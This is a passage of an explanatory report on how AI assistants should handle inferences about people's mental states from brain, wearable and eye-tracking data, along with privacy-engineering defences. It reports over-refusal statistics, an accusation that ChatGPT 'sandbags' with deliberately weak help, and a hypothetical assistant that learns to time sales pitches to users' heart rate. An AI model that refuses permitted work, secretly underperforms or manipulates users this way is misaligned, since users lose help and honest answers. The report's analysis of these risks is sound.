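The documents about model behaviour are more general. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to provide private or sensitive information about people on request. The 2025 versions make an exception for transforming material the user has supplied, for example by summarizing or classifying it. This makes sense for a user's own medical letter, but a manager could also paste in an employee's sleep record and ask what it suggests about the employee's mental health. The answer would be sensitive information that wasn't in the record, and the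 exception doesn't clearly settle whether the model should give it.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies mainly on judgement. Claude is meant to weigh privacy and freedom from undue surveillance against other values, and to take into account that unnecessary refusals have downsides too. The constitution also lists a few things Claude must never do, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, but none of them concerns inferences about people's minds.

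### When to refuse and when to hedge

OpenAI set out a more specific rule in its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a safety report that accompanied the model. GPT-4o could listen to people's voices, so users might ask it to guess things about a speaker. The company distinguished two kinds of guess:

- **Ungrounded inference** is a conclusion that the audio can't support, such as the speaker's intelligence, religion or sexual orientation. OpenAI trained the model to refuse.
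- **Sensitive trait attribution** is a conclusion that the audio could plausibly support, such as the speaker's accent or nationality. OpenAI trained the model to answer cautiously, for example by saying that someone *sounds* British.

In OpenAI's tests, an early version of the model handled 60% of requests correctly, and the released version handled 84%.

The distinction is useful because it makes the response depend on the evidence. It would be harder to apply to brain and body data, where whether an inference is grounded depends on the sensor, the amount of data and the person. A watch can support a cautious statement about how long someone slept, but not about how stressed they feel right now. The distinction also doesn't address privacy, which even accurate inferences can violate.

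OpenAI was still applying at least part of the rule in April 2025, when its system card for o3 and o4-mini reported tests of whether the models refused to make ungrounded inferences, this time from pictures of people. It is unclear whether the company's 2026 models follow the full two-part rule. Starting with GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI trained models to give a safe partial answer in many cases where earlier models would have refused, so newer models may hedge more often.

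### How assistants behave in tests

Most measurements of how readily models infer private facts use text. In a 2024 study, Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for details such as age, income and location. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. A clue could be as slight as a mention of a "hook turn", an unusual traffic manoeuvre that points to Melbourne. Safety training did little to prevent this, as even the models that refused most often refused only about one request in ten. In a follow-up with photographs, the best model inferred personal attributes with up to 78% accuracy.

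Other benchmarks test whether assistants share information only in appropriate contexts, often using the theory of contextual integrity. PrivacyLens (2024) gave models access to simulated emails and messages and asked them to complete ordinary tasks, such as writing to a colleague. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in 26% of cases, even when instructed to protect privacy. CIMemories (2025) gave assistants long profiles of imaginary users and checked which details the assistants revealed. GPT-5 inappropriately revealed 0.1% of the details after one task but 9.6% after 40. This matters for ChatGPT's health connections because an assistant with constant access to health data has many chances to reveal it inappropriately.

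These four tests used writing, photographs or written facts about people. None included EEG, pulse or eye-movement data, so they can't show whether an assistant would refuse to estimate an employee's mood from a smartwatch's data. Models that readily infer someone's income from their comments may attempt this just as readily, and the EEG results suggest that their answers would often be guesses.

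Developers also have to avoid the opposite mistake of refusing harmless requests. In a 2023 test using XSTest, a set of 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% outright. GPT-4 refused about 6%, mostly questions about the private details of fictional characters. A model that similarly refuses requests because they contain words such as "depression" or "brain data" could turn away someone with epilepsy who wants help understanding their own recordings.

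Assistants can be inconsistent about what they will predict. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that ChatGPT and Claude both declined to estimate when the columnist would die, but ChatGPT was willing to grade his longevity, which requires much the same prediction.

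## Which inferences should an assistant refuse, even when asked?

No authority has settled which mental-state inferences an AI assistant should refuse to make. The case for refusing is strongest when someone asks about a person they have power over. People who ask about their own data should usually get an answer, stated no more confidently than the evidence allows. An assistant could also infer, without being asked, that a user is tired and quietly choose that moment to persuade them. Refusing requests can't prevent this, so unrequested inferences need a separate rule.

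### What existing guidance says about refusal

The Council of Europe draft asks developers to restrict access and arrange independent oversight if a system can make sensitive inferences about people's minds. It doesn't say when an assistant should refuse a request.

*Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany, 2025) proposes that AI models that interpret brain signals should have the same duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality as a doctor or lawyer. A second "guardian" model would check each proposed action or data transfer and block any that broke these duties. For example, the system should refuse an advertiser's request for a user's EEG patterns. The paper also warns that a system would be useless if it refused every harmless request to analyse brain signals, and paternalistic if it overruled a user's considered choice.

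Their proposal fits best when the person using the system is also wearing the sensor, as with a brain implant. But an assistant's user may be the wearer's boss. Loyalty to the user would then mean helping the boss, so the assistant would need to owe its duty to the data subject, the person the data describe.

In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) consider refusals by robots and other autonomous systems in general. They argue that a machine should always give reasons for refusing and that people should be able to override some refusals. A user could override a refusal that protects only the user, but not one that protects bystanders, who haven't accepted the risk.

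They would also let users override refusals on legal or ethical grounds, provided the users understand the violation and accept liability for it. This is a poor fit for mental privacy, because a manager who exposes an employee's depression can't undo the exposure by accepting liability.

### Five questions and four responses

The following test is a reconstruction from these proposals, existing laws and the evidence on accuracy. It is not a published standard. It asks:

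- Whose data is it?
- Who is asking, and what power do they have over that person?
- What would the assistant infer?
- What will someone do with the answer?
- Can the data support the inference at all?

Better technology could change whether the data can support an inference, but it wouldn't settle the other questions about whether the assistant should answer. It therefore helps to imagine a decoder that is never wrong. If answering would be unacceptable even with that decoder, the assistant should refuse no matter how accurate the real one is. Otherwise, how much the assistant can say depends on the real evidence.

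An inference from weak evidence can still cause harm because someone may act on it, as *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* (Chandler, 2025) points out.

An assistant has four main ways to respond:

1. **Answer**, when the request is acceptable and the evidence is good. An example is how long the user slept.
2. **Answer with stated uncertainty**, when the data are relevant but could easily mislead.
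3. **Help with a narrower task**, such as describing a change in heart rate without naming an emotion.
4. **Refuse**, when the inference would wrong someone or the data can't support any useful answer.

One precedent for such a range is Ai2's *Broadening the scope of noncompliance*, which describes suitable responses to problematic requests, from refusing outright to admitting inability or adding a disclaimer.

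A statement of uncertainty should help the person decide what to do. "Your watch's stress score often doesn't match how people feel" is more useful than "this is not medical advice".

The wording of a refusal matters too. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) separates refusals that call the request inappropriate from those that only name a type of harmful content. An assistant can tell a worried parent that a watch is a poor guide to mood without scolding them for asking. The Hastings Center says that health professionals who refuse a service on grounds of conscience should say so and promptly refer the patient to someone willing to help. An assistant could similarly suggest a doctor, a lawyer or a direct conversation.

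An assistant should also refuse openly. Philosophy of Computing's post *Blind Refusal* accuses ChatGPT of "sandbagging", or giving deliberately weak help. A deliberately poor analysis of someone's EEG could be worse than a refusal, because the user might believe it.

The table applies the test to eight requests.

| Request | Acceptable if the answer were always right? | Can the data support it? | Response |
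|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks about their own sleep and stress | Yes | Sleep length fairly well, momentary stress poorly | Answer on sleep, state uncertainty on stress |
| A user asks if their own EEG shows their sexual orientation | Yes, if it is really their data | No | Refuse to guess |
| An employer makes a worker ask for his own stress score | No | Poorly | Help with a narrower task |
| A manager uploads a team's headset scores | No | Poorly | Refuse |
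| A parent asks about a teenager's mood from a watch | Sometimes | Poorly | Help with a narrower task |
| Someone asks if a partner's heart rate shows lying | Rarely | No | Refuse |
| Police ask what a suspect recognizes | Not under coercion | Only in a controlled test | Refuse |
| A clinician or researcher asks with consent | Yes | Depends on the task | Answer with stated uncertainty |

### Questions about one's own data

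Suppose a user connects a smartwatch and asks whether they slept badly and felt stressed last week. The assistant can report how long they slept. For stress, it should describe what changed in the body and give several possible causes. For example, if their resting heart rate was six beats per minute above normal on two nights, the cause might have been stress, alcohol or an infection.

The assistant could also suggest a better test: rating their stress several times a day for a few weeks and comparing the ratings with the watch's score would show users how well it works for them. For about a third of the students in the Dutch study, the watch tended to show less stress when they felt more, so users would learn more from their own comparison than from a general claim about accuracy.

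Some users will worry about every unusual number, and assistants can be unreliable. These are the main arguments against answering, but they don't justify withholding users' own data. ChatGPT once graded the same heart data anywhere from F to B, which is a good reason to prefer simple calculations that users can check.

A question about sexual orientation is different because an ordinary recording provides no basis for an answer. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste list sexual orientation among the things consumer devices can infer from brain signals recorded at the scalp. But even if brain responses to carefully chosen images differ on average between groups, a recording of someone meditating contains no responses to those images. The assistant should decline to guess, explain why, and offer to talk about whatever prompted the question.

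A guess about someone's sexual orientation could do real harm. A person who is unsure of their orientation may trust a supposed brain measurement over their own feelings. The recording may also belong to someone other than the user, perhaps in a country where homosexuality is a crime. Developers in the EU also have a legal reason for caution, because the AI Act bans systems that infer sexual orientation from biometric data.

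When no sound method exists for an inference, an assistant that refuses to guess withholds no knowledge, and it can still calculate anything the recording does contain, such as alpha power. A user could argue that adults are entitled to explore their own data, even with poor tools, and that would be a strong argument if a sound method existed.

The hardest case in this group is a worker who writes, "My manager wants a stress score from my headset by five o'clock." He is asking about himself, but his employer wants the answer. Slavkovik and colleagues' reasoning would let him override a refusal because he bears the risk. But their argument assumes that he chose to take that risk, and here his employer made the choice.

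The assistant should decline to score the employee's stress for his employer. It can privately explain to him what the recording contains, write a short statement for his manager that the data can't reliably show his stress, and help him find out whether he may opt out. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help people evade unjust or illegitimate rules, and an assistant that refused to help him avoid unlawful monitoring would in effect be siding with his employer.

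The worker may object that the statement won't satisfy his manager and that he would rather hand over a meaningless number than lose his job. That is a reasonable judgement about his own situation, and it makes this the least certain of the eight verdicts. The case for refusing is that employers would have more reason to demand such scores from everyone if assistants readily produced them.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a system should pause when it detects confusion or pressure, explain the risks, and continue if the user shows real understanding. An assistant should look for signs of pressure in what the user writes rather than in their pulse or EEG, because inferring pressure from those signals would be another unreliable mental-state inference, like the one the pause is meant to protect the user from.

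### Questions about other people

An assistant should refuse when a manager uploads a team's headset scores and asks who is stressed or losing interest. Employees can't easily refuse to wear the headset, and the manager can use the answer against them. Santa Clara University's *The Brain Is the Next Platform* notes that the US federal health privacy law wouldn't protect them.

Offering a team average instead can still reveal one person's score. Suppose a team of five has an average focus score of 60, which rises to 65 on a day when one person is absent. If the other four people's scores haven't changed, the absent person's usual score is 5 × 60 − 4 × 65 = 40. A better alternative is to help the manager write an anonymous survey about workload.

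A manager might say that the employees agreed, but an assistant can't confirm from a spreadsheet that UNESCO's conditions for voluntary monitoring were met. Each worker must actively opt in and be able to leave at any time, and workers and their representatives must share in the decision to use the technology. Employers also need workers' explicit approval to share such data outside the business, so uploading it to an outside assistant might itself break the rules. A properly run programme would need its own agreed system, with limits on who sees the results.

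Parents have a better claim, because they are responsible for their children and may be the first to notice that something is wrong. But a teenager also has an interest in privacy. UNESCO tells governments to uphold children's privacy and their right to express their views on matters that affect them, while permitting medical and other well-justified uses that serve the child's interests.

If a parent asks whether their teenage daughter's watch data shows that she is depressed, the assistant should not label her mood. It can help the parent check whether her sleep has changed, preferably with her knowledge, and suggest how to raise the subject with her. Parents have a stronger case for seeing a younger child's data than a 17-year-old's.

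Neither the Apple nor the Google model described earlier has been shown to detect when a particular person is becoming depressed. A hidden label might still save a life, but a normal reading could also falsely reassure the parent. If the parent mentions talk of suicide, self-harm or giving away possessions, the assistant should respond to those signs urgently, whatever the watch shows.

The case for judging a partner's honesty from their heart rate is even weaker. A person's pulse may rise because they are lying, but also because they are angry or afraid of not being believed. In 2003, the US National Research Council concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident could distinguish lies from truth at rates well above chance but well below perfection, in people who hadn't learned to beat them. Those tests combine several body signals with a planned series of questions, so heart rate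 from a watch worn during an argument is much weaker evidence.

The assistant should therefore refuse to say whether the partner lied and explain that the pulse can't show it. This holds even if the partner agreed to the test, because agreement doesn't improve the evidence. A false accusation that a machine seems to support could be dangerous in an abusive relationship. The person asking may find the refusal frustrating, and they may have good reason for suspicion. The assistant can help them think through what they know or prepare for a conversation.

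An assistant should be more cautious with police requests because a mistake could send someone to prison. It should not tell an officer whether a suspect's EEG shows that he recognizes a weapon. Guterres's recommendations to the UN are consistent with this. According to CAFE, US courts have not yet worked out how constitutional limits on searches apply to reading brain signals.

The best argument for helping the police is that P300 tests can detect knowledge better than chance, and an innocent suspect might want one. An expert could run a voluntary test with a proper design and face questions about it in court. An assistant that receives a recording from one side of a case can't provide those safeguards. It can still explain the research to an officer, a judge or a defence lawyer, including how the tests can fail.

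### Clinicians and researchers

Clinical and research requests are usually acceptable when the person whose data is used has consented and the answer serves the purpose they agreed to. The Council of Europe draft recognizes diagnosis, treatment, rehabilitation and assistive uses of neural data as legitimate aims. An assistant could help a neurologist find possible seizures in a recording, or help a researcher test a stress decoder on people outside its training data. It should report the error rates and leave the diagnosis to the clinician.

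Consent to a study has limits. If volunteers gave EEG data for research on attention, the assistant should question a request to work out which of them have depression, even if the researcher means well.

Local law can also forbid inferences that would otherwise be acceptable. An Illinois law forbids licensed therapists to let AI "detect emotions or mental states". Violators can be fined up to $10,000, according to the National Law Review, and the law exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. A therapist in Illinois might therefore break the law by asking an assistant to estimate a client's mood from watch data, though the client could probably ask the same question legally. The ban helps prevent therapists from relying on weak inferences, but it applies even if the client consents or the tool is well tested.

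Anyone can claim to be a doctor in a chat, so for sensitive requests a developer could instead rely on verified access through a hospital or research institution. Some honest clinicians who use ordinary accounts would then get less help.

### Objections to refusing

The most basic objection to refusing is that people have a right to information about themselves. A company may already have worked out that a user is probably depressed, and it would be strange if the user were the only person who couldn't ask. *Neurotechnological Applications and the Protection of Mental Privacy* (López‑Silva, Wajnerman‑Paz and Molnar‑Gabor, 2024) treats people's own control as central to mental privacy, and blocking people from their own information doesn't give them more control.

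This is why the test above favours answering people who ask about themselves. When there is a risk, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend "soft paternalism", an idea they take from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The system warns the user or suggests a less invasive option, then lets them decide.

Refusal can also block medical and accessibility benefits. Someone who can't speak may rely on an implant that decodes attempted or inner speech, and a filter that rejected requests to "read thoughts" would silence them. UNESCO notes that brain-computer interfaces could also help people with speech or movement impairments return to work. An assistant should decode what such users are trying to communicate, but this doesn't justify searching the same signals for things they have chosen not to say.

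Emergencies can justify acting without the usual permission. UNESCO makes an exception to its consent rules for life-threatening medical emergencies. A drowsiness alarm can also go off without the driver's prior permission, but sending the drowsiness estimate to the driver's insurer would need a separate justification.

Suicide risk is a harder case because a missed warning and a false one can both do serious harm. California's companion chatbot law requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service, according to the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory. From July 2027, operators must also report on their protocols each year and use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

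California thus requires a kind of mental-state inference that Illinois forbids therapists to delegate to AI. The two laws are easier to reconcile than they seem, because what the user expresses triggers California's duty to refer them. A written statement of wanting to die is much better evidence than a change in heart-rate variability could be. California's law therefore does not support secretly screening everyone's watch data for suicide risk.

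Critics may also say that refusal is pointless when substitutes are easy to find. A manager could sort the headset scores in a spreadsheet, write a decoder with another program, or perhaps learn as much from messages as from sensors.

Refusal can't be the only protection, because a user may be able to make the same inference another way. It still matters, because an assistant makes the inference easier, even for users without technical skill, and may make a guess sound like expert analysis. Because other data can substitute for brain and body data, the same rule should apply to both. If an assistant won't estimate an employee's depression from EEG, it shouldn't do so from the employee's emails.

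The most difficult practical objection is that an assistant can't verify whose data it has. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that an impostor could pose as the data subject and ask for raw brain recordings. One way to handle this is to ask what would happen if the user's claim were false. Let *p* be the probability that the data really belong to the user, *B* the benefit of answering if they do, and *H* the harm to someone else if they don't. Answering does more good than harm on average when

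*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*.

If 95% of people who say a recording is their own are telling the truth, the harm in each dishonest case would have to be more than 19 times the benefit in each honest one to outweigh it. The harm from calculating a sleep total would fall well below that threshold. A guess about sexual orientation might exceed it, because the benefit is close to zero and the harm could be extreme. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and the benefit and harm fall on different people, so the formula is only a guide. It does show that an assistant needn't demand proof of identity before every harmless calculation.

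### Strict, consent-based and use-based views

Under a strict rule, assistants would refuse all mental-state inferences from brain and body data, perhaps with exceptions for medicine and safety. Developers could easily test compliance, impostors would gain nothing, and employers would have no score to demand. Users might also lose little accurate information, since most decoders work poorly on new people. But the rule would stop people from investigating their own stress, and it would become harder to defend as decoders improved.

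On a consent-based view, the data subject decides which inferences to allow. This respects people who want to share their data with a doctor, a partner or a researcher. It works less well for a worker whose manager wants his score, since he may consent because he fears losing his job.

On a use-based view, the assistant would consider what is likely to happen to the data subject. The World Economic Forum (2025) comes close to this view when it argues for rules against harmful inferences from any kind of data. But an assistant often doesn't know how an inference will be used, and a user who wants to hide the use can lie.

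The most workable approach for a general assistant is to consider consent when people ask about themselves, consider likely use when they ask about others, and always refuse where power is very unequal or the data can't support an answer. Supporters of a strict rule could fairly object that this leaves a lot to the assistant's judgement, which is also imperfect.

### Inferences nobody requested

An assistant with access to data from a user's watch could detect that their pulse is high late at night and choose that moment to offer a subscription. The user hasn't asked for an inference, so the assistant has no request to refuse.

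Such influence may not require an explicit estimate of emotion. A system rewarded for sales could learn by trial and error that offers succeed more often when the user's heart rate follows a certain pattern. It could do this without labeling the user "anxious" or "tired", so a rule that only prohibited naming emotions would not cover it.

This is the kind of feedback loop that concerns the Ethics Advice Mechanism. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that people may not notice when a system acts on signals outside their awareness. These are mostly warnings about what could happen and don't show that today's assistants persuade people this way. MedCity News (2025) argues that heart-rate variability may currently be a more practical tool for manipulation than EEG. It notes that the European Commission let Google buy Fitbit only on condition that Google kept Fitbit health data separate and didn't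 use it for targeted advertising.

UNESCO's Recommendation asks governments to prohibit the manipulative use of neural data in recommender systems and to restrict its use for nudging, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*. A sensible rule for assistants would go further and bar them from using any brain or body data to decide how to sell to or persuade a user. General consent in the terms of service shouldn't be enough to allow this, because the user can't recognize and reject each attempt at persuasion.

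Some automatic adaptation is useful. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe sleep headbands that monitor EEG and play sounds in response, which is what their owners bought them to do. They also discuss a robotic arm that detects when a paralysed user's brain is preparing to reach for something. This could make the arm more responsive, but the arm shouldn't move until the user consciously intends it to.

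One way to distinguish help from manipulation is to ask whether an adaptation to a user's mental state would still work if the user knew about it. Simpler directions still help a drowsy driver who knows why the car is giving them, whereas a sales pitch timed for when someone is exhausted depends on their not knowing. Users should also be able to see such adaptations and turn them off.

Ordinary conversation needs a looser rule, since an assistant has to respond to what people write. A sympathetic reply to someone who says their father has just died involves an inference about their feelings. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes the "user model", a language model's set of inferences about a person during a conversation, and cites earlier work arguing that developers have an ethical duty to show it to users. Showing it would let users correct mistakes, but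 it could also expose them to guesses about their religion or health that they never wanted to see.

The same difficulty arises when an assistant comes across something sensitive while doing another task. A user who asks for a chart of their steps may not want to hear that they could be pregnant, especially as the guess may be wrong. The assistant should normally describe an unusual measurement and offer to explain what it might mean, without naming a possible condition unprompted. If the data strongly suggest an immediate danger, such as a dangerously low oxygen level, the assistant should say so at once and tell the user to check the reading and get help.

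## Can limits be built into devices and data?

Engineers can prevent some inferences by withholding data from apps or altering it before apps receive it. Withholding is more dependable, because an app can't analyse a signal it never receives. Filters that hide a person's identity often fail against attackers who adapt to them. Adding noise can provide a mathematical guarantee of privacy, but enough noise to protect one person may make that person's data useless. All of these methods depend on the device's maker, whose software handles the signal first.

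### Why refusal isn't enough

An assistant can refuse a request only if it recognizes what the data are. A manager could delete employees' names from a file of headset recordings, rename the EEG columns "sensor 1" and "sensor 2", describe the data as readings from a machine, and ask for help finding unusual patterns.

The manager could also avoid a chatbot's refusal by using a model that isn't a chatbot. Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *User Identity Protection in EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, trained small neural networks on seven public EEG datasets, each covering 8 to 292 people. On recordings left out of training, the networks picked the right person 70% of the time on average.

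### Keeping the signal on the device

Apple's Vision Pro headset tracks the wearer's eyes but keeps that data from apps. When someone looks at a button, 9to5Mac explains, the operating system highlights it on the device without notifying the app. The app receives only the item the wearer selects by tapping two fingers together. Apple's reason, quoted by AppleInsider, is that where people look and for how long "may reveal our thought process". According to Apple's *Eyes, Hands & Privacy* (2025), the company doesn't receive this data either.

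A shopping app on the Vision Pro can therefore record which shoes a customer opened, but not which ones they kept glancing at. The same restriction keeps the data from useful apps. An app that looked for signs of reading difficulties in children's eye movements couldn't work on this headset unless Apple built the analysis into the operating system and gave the app only the result.

Other makers have chosen differently. Maynard and colleagues found that the Meta Quest Pro and the Varjo XR-4 can give apps fairly raw gaze data if permission prompts or system settings allow it. Samsung's Galaxy XR lets apps request coarse or fine eye tracking. However, an app needs fine access to use the power-saving graphics that follow the wearer's gaze, so users may have to share precise gaze data to get smoother graphics.

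Even when a device withholds gaze data, other outputs can reveal it, as the Vision Pro's avatars did before Apple fixed the flaw. Maynard and colleagues' frame-rate attack sweeps an invisible object, which takes a lot of computing power to draw, across the wearer's view. The frame rate changes when the object crosses the area drawn in full detail, and the timing of the change shows where the person is looking. They didn't test the attack on the Vision Pro, but that headset also lets apps read performance statistics. A simple detector recognized the sweeping almost perfectly in their tests, though an attacker might learn to disguise it.

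Developers can also train models without collecting everyone's recordings in one place. *Differentially Private EEG Feature Anonymization* (Sadiq and Toorani, 2026) describes this approach, called federated learning, for hospitals. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients' EEG and sends only the updated model to a central server, which averages the copies. The updates can themselves reveal information about the training data, so some systems use encryption-like masking that lets the server see only the combined update. Federated learning protects the people whose data trained the model, but not the people the model is later used on.

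### Removing identity from a signal

Some apps need more data than the user's final selection. In *App Stores for the Brain*, Bonaci, Calo and Chizeck (2014) proposed a "BCI Anonymizer" for brain-computer interfaces (BCIs). It would be built into the user's device, split the raw EEG into components and give each app only the ones it needed. The device would never store or transmit the raw signal. They compared this to a phone that restricts apps' access to the address book.

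Their paper proposes a design but doesn't test it. The design also leaves a problem when the component an app legitimately needs is the one that reveals a secret. A spelling app, for example, can use the P300 to detect which letter the user wants. If the app shows bank logos instead of letters, the same response may reveal the user's bank, which is roughly how Martinovic's attack on a gaming headset worked. Releasing only the "chosen" item wouldn't solve this. A P300 can occur without the user deliberately choosing anything, so a finger tap is a much safer trigger.

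Later researchers tried to alter the signal so that it remained useful for one task but no longer identified the person. Fuhrmeister, Pelzer and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Privacy and Utility*, did this for sleep staging with an autoencoder, a network that takes in a signal and produces a modified copy. They trained it to minimize

L = a × L(sleep) − b × L(identity) + c × L(distance),

where L(sleep) is the error of a sleep-staging model on the copy, L(identity) is the error of a model that tries to recognize the person, and L(distance) measures how far the copy differs from the original. The constants a, b and c set the importance of each. The minus sign rewards the autoencoder for confusing the identification model.

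On recordings from 35 people, the filter reduced identification accuracy from 86% to 3%, about chance. Sleep-staging accuracy fell only from 78% to 76%, although the loss was larger for REM sleep. But when Fuhrmeister and colleagues trained a new identification model on the filtered recordings, it was right 65% of the time. The filter had mostly blocked identification by one particular model, and an attacker who knew which people some of the filtered recordings came from could train another.

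Meng and colleagues instead added a decoy to each brain recording, a tiny disturbance strongly related to the person's identity. A network trained on the altered recordings learns to recognize the disturbance rather than the person's brain activity, so it is poor at identifying the same person in other sessions. Average identification accuracy fell from 70% to about 20%, while accuracy on the intended tasks fell from 65% to 62%. But on the largest seizure dataset, one network's accuracy on the intended task fell from 75% to 66%.

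The decoy was much weaker against a type of network that Meng and colleagues hadn't used to design it. That network's identification accuracy fell only from 55% to 48% when each EEG segment had its own disturbance, though it fell to 26% when all of a person's segments shared one. But Meng and colleagues point out that the shared disturbance is unique to each person, so it could itself be used to identify them. There is also little reason to expect the method to protect someone from an attacker who already has an unaltered recording of them and trains on it.

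Gaze filters have done somewhat better in a more demanding test. Aziz and Komogortsev (2025), in *Privacy Enhancement for Gaze Data Using a Noise-Infused Autoencoder*, compressed short stretches of gaze data, added random noise to the compressed version and rebuilt the signal. Even after they retrained the identification model on the filtered data, it picked the right person out of 105 only 10.5% of the time, compared with 82% on the original data and about 1% by chance.

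The strongest setting of Aziz and Komogortsev's filter moved gaze positions by about one degree, similar to the error of many commercial eye trackers. That is probably acceptable for animating an avatar, but it would be a bigger problem for studying how someone reads, because the filter blurs brief eye movements and short pauses. They suggest that some identifying information survives in the timing of the movements, which the filter doesn't change.

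Simpler alterations may not work at all. *Trade-offs in Privacy-Preserving Eye Tracking through Iris Obfuscation* (2025) found that blurring or adding noise to images of the eye didn't stop deep-learning models from identifying people by their irises.

Hiding identity also protects only part of mental privacy. An employer who hands out headsets already knows who is wearing each one, and a filter designed to preserve a focus score still lets the employer see that score.

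### Differential privacy for gaze

The filters above were successful against the models that researchers happened to test. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any analysis can reveal about whether one person's data was included. A randomized procedure M satisfies it if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

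The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. If ε is 0.1, including Alice's data can make any result at most about 11% more likely. If ε is 1, it can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely. A smaller ε gives better privacy but requires more noise.

The noise must be large enough to hide even the most unusual person's data. Suppose a company wants to publish the average length of people's fixations, and each person's average lies between 0.11 and 2.75 seconds. With 20 people, changing one person's data can move the group average by at most 2.64/20, or 0.13 seconds. A standard method adds random noise whose average size is this maximum change divided by ε. For ε = 1, that is 0.13 seconds, about half the length of a typical fixation. With 2,000 people it would be about a thousandth of a second, and with one person it would be 2.64 seconds, which would make the published average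 useless.

Differential privacy is therefore well suited to statistics about large groups, but much harder to use in an app that responds to one person's gaze.

Steil, Hagestedt and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy*, applied differential privacy to individuals' data. Twenty people wore a virtual reality headset and read a comic, an online newspaper and a textbook for about ten minutes each. Software summarized their eye movements in 52 features, such as fixation length and pupil size, and then added noise. The study tested whether the noisy data could still be used to recognize the type of document, which was the useful task, and whether an attacker could use it to identify the reader.

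At ε = 15, an attacker who had trained on noise-free data from the same people identified the reader only 6.4% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. A model could still recognize the document type about 70% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. Hiding readers' gender when the training data was also noisy lowered accuracy on document type further, to about 55%.

This is a good practical result for a small group, but the formal guarantee is extremely weak. At ε = 15, one person's data could in principle make a result e^15, or about 3.3 million, times more likely. As with the filters, the evidence of protection is that Steil and colleagues' attacks failed, and a better attack might succeed.

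Adding noise to continuous gaze data creates further problems. Steil and colleagues warn that an attacker could remove noise from raw gaze positions just by smoothing them, so they added the noise to summaries instead. Successive gaze positions are also closely correlated, and *Privacy-preserving Scanpath Comparison for Pervasive Eye Tracking* (2024) notes that standard forms of differential privacy are vulnerable to such correlations. The survey *Eye-tracked Virtual Reality* (2023) says that the noise needed for a privacy guarantee can make the experience of real-time apps significantly worse.

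Combining people's data without adding noise can still expose individuals. *Differential Privacy for Eye-Tracking Data* (2019) showed that a heatmap of where a group looked doesn't guarantee privacy. If only one viewer looked at a particular spot, for example, the map can reveal that person's gaze.

Sadiq and Toorani faced a similar trade-off when they added noise to features of patients' EEG. They found it difficult to keep the data useful in a small clinical dataset with patient groups of unequal size.

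### A password for inner speech

An implant for someone who can't speak has to decode silent words, so withholding or blurring the signal would defeat its purpose. Kunz and colleagues instead let the user control decoding with a system that produces text only after it detects a chosen keyword, said silently.

In real-time tests with one participant, the system correctly detected whether the keyword was present 98.75% of the time (95% confidence interval: 93.2% to almost 100%). This is encouraging, but the test was short compared with daily life. A person may think in words for many hours a day, so even a low rate of false detections could occasionally switch the system on by accident. When the system misses the keyword, the user has to try again before they can communicate.

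Kunz and colleagues also developed a safeguard for implants that decode *attempted* speech. They trained the decoder on both attempted and inner speech but labeled all the inner speech as silence. The decoder could learn the difference partly because average brain activity changes when someone intends to move their mouth. It largely stopped producing words from inner speech and decoded attempted speech about as well as before. They tested this only on stored recordings and describe both safeguards as initial explorations.

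Both methods restrict what the system outputs, not what the electrodes record. A locked system must still process the user's brain activity to detect the keyword. The recordings that train a decoder to ignore inner speech could also train another decoder to transcribe it if someone replaced the "silence" labels with the words.

### What these methods can't prevent

A filter can be relied on to remove only the information its designers chose to target. *Protecting Multiple Types of Privacy Simultaneously in EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) describes a method that hides identity, gender and experience with brain-computer interfaces together, but its designers had to choose those three traits and train against each one. If researchers later find a sign of epilepsy or depression in the same recordings, the method doesn't ensure that the filter has removed it.

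Releasing only a result protects better against future discoveries, because no later model can recover information the result doesn't contain. But results can reveal more when combined. Apple's behavioural model used only summaries such as step counts, so an app that received those summaries without the raw signals could also try to infer depression or pregnancy.

Differential privacy doesn't require designers to predict every inference, but its protection is strong only when ε is small. It also doesn't stop researchers from learning general facts. If a study that perfectly protects its participants' privacy finds that a certain gaze pattern indicates fatigue, an employer can apply that finding to a worker who never took part.

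None of these methods protects users from a device maker that wants the data. The maker writes the software that withholds gaze, runs the filter or waits for the keyword, and could change it in an update. It may also have a commercial reason to do so, since companies are interested in using eye tracking to monitor attention and for advertising, according to Tech Policy Press. Makers may also have little reason to police other companies' apps. Bonaci and colleagues pointed out that US law shields platforms from liability for third-party apps, and suggested reconsidering that protection for brain-computer interfaces. They also suggested having a central authority review every such app before the public could use it.
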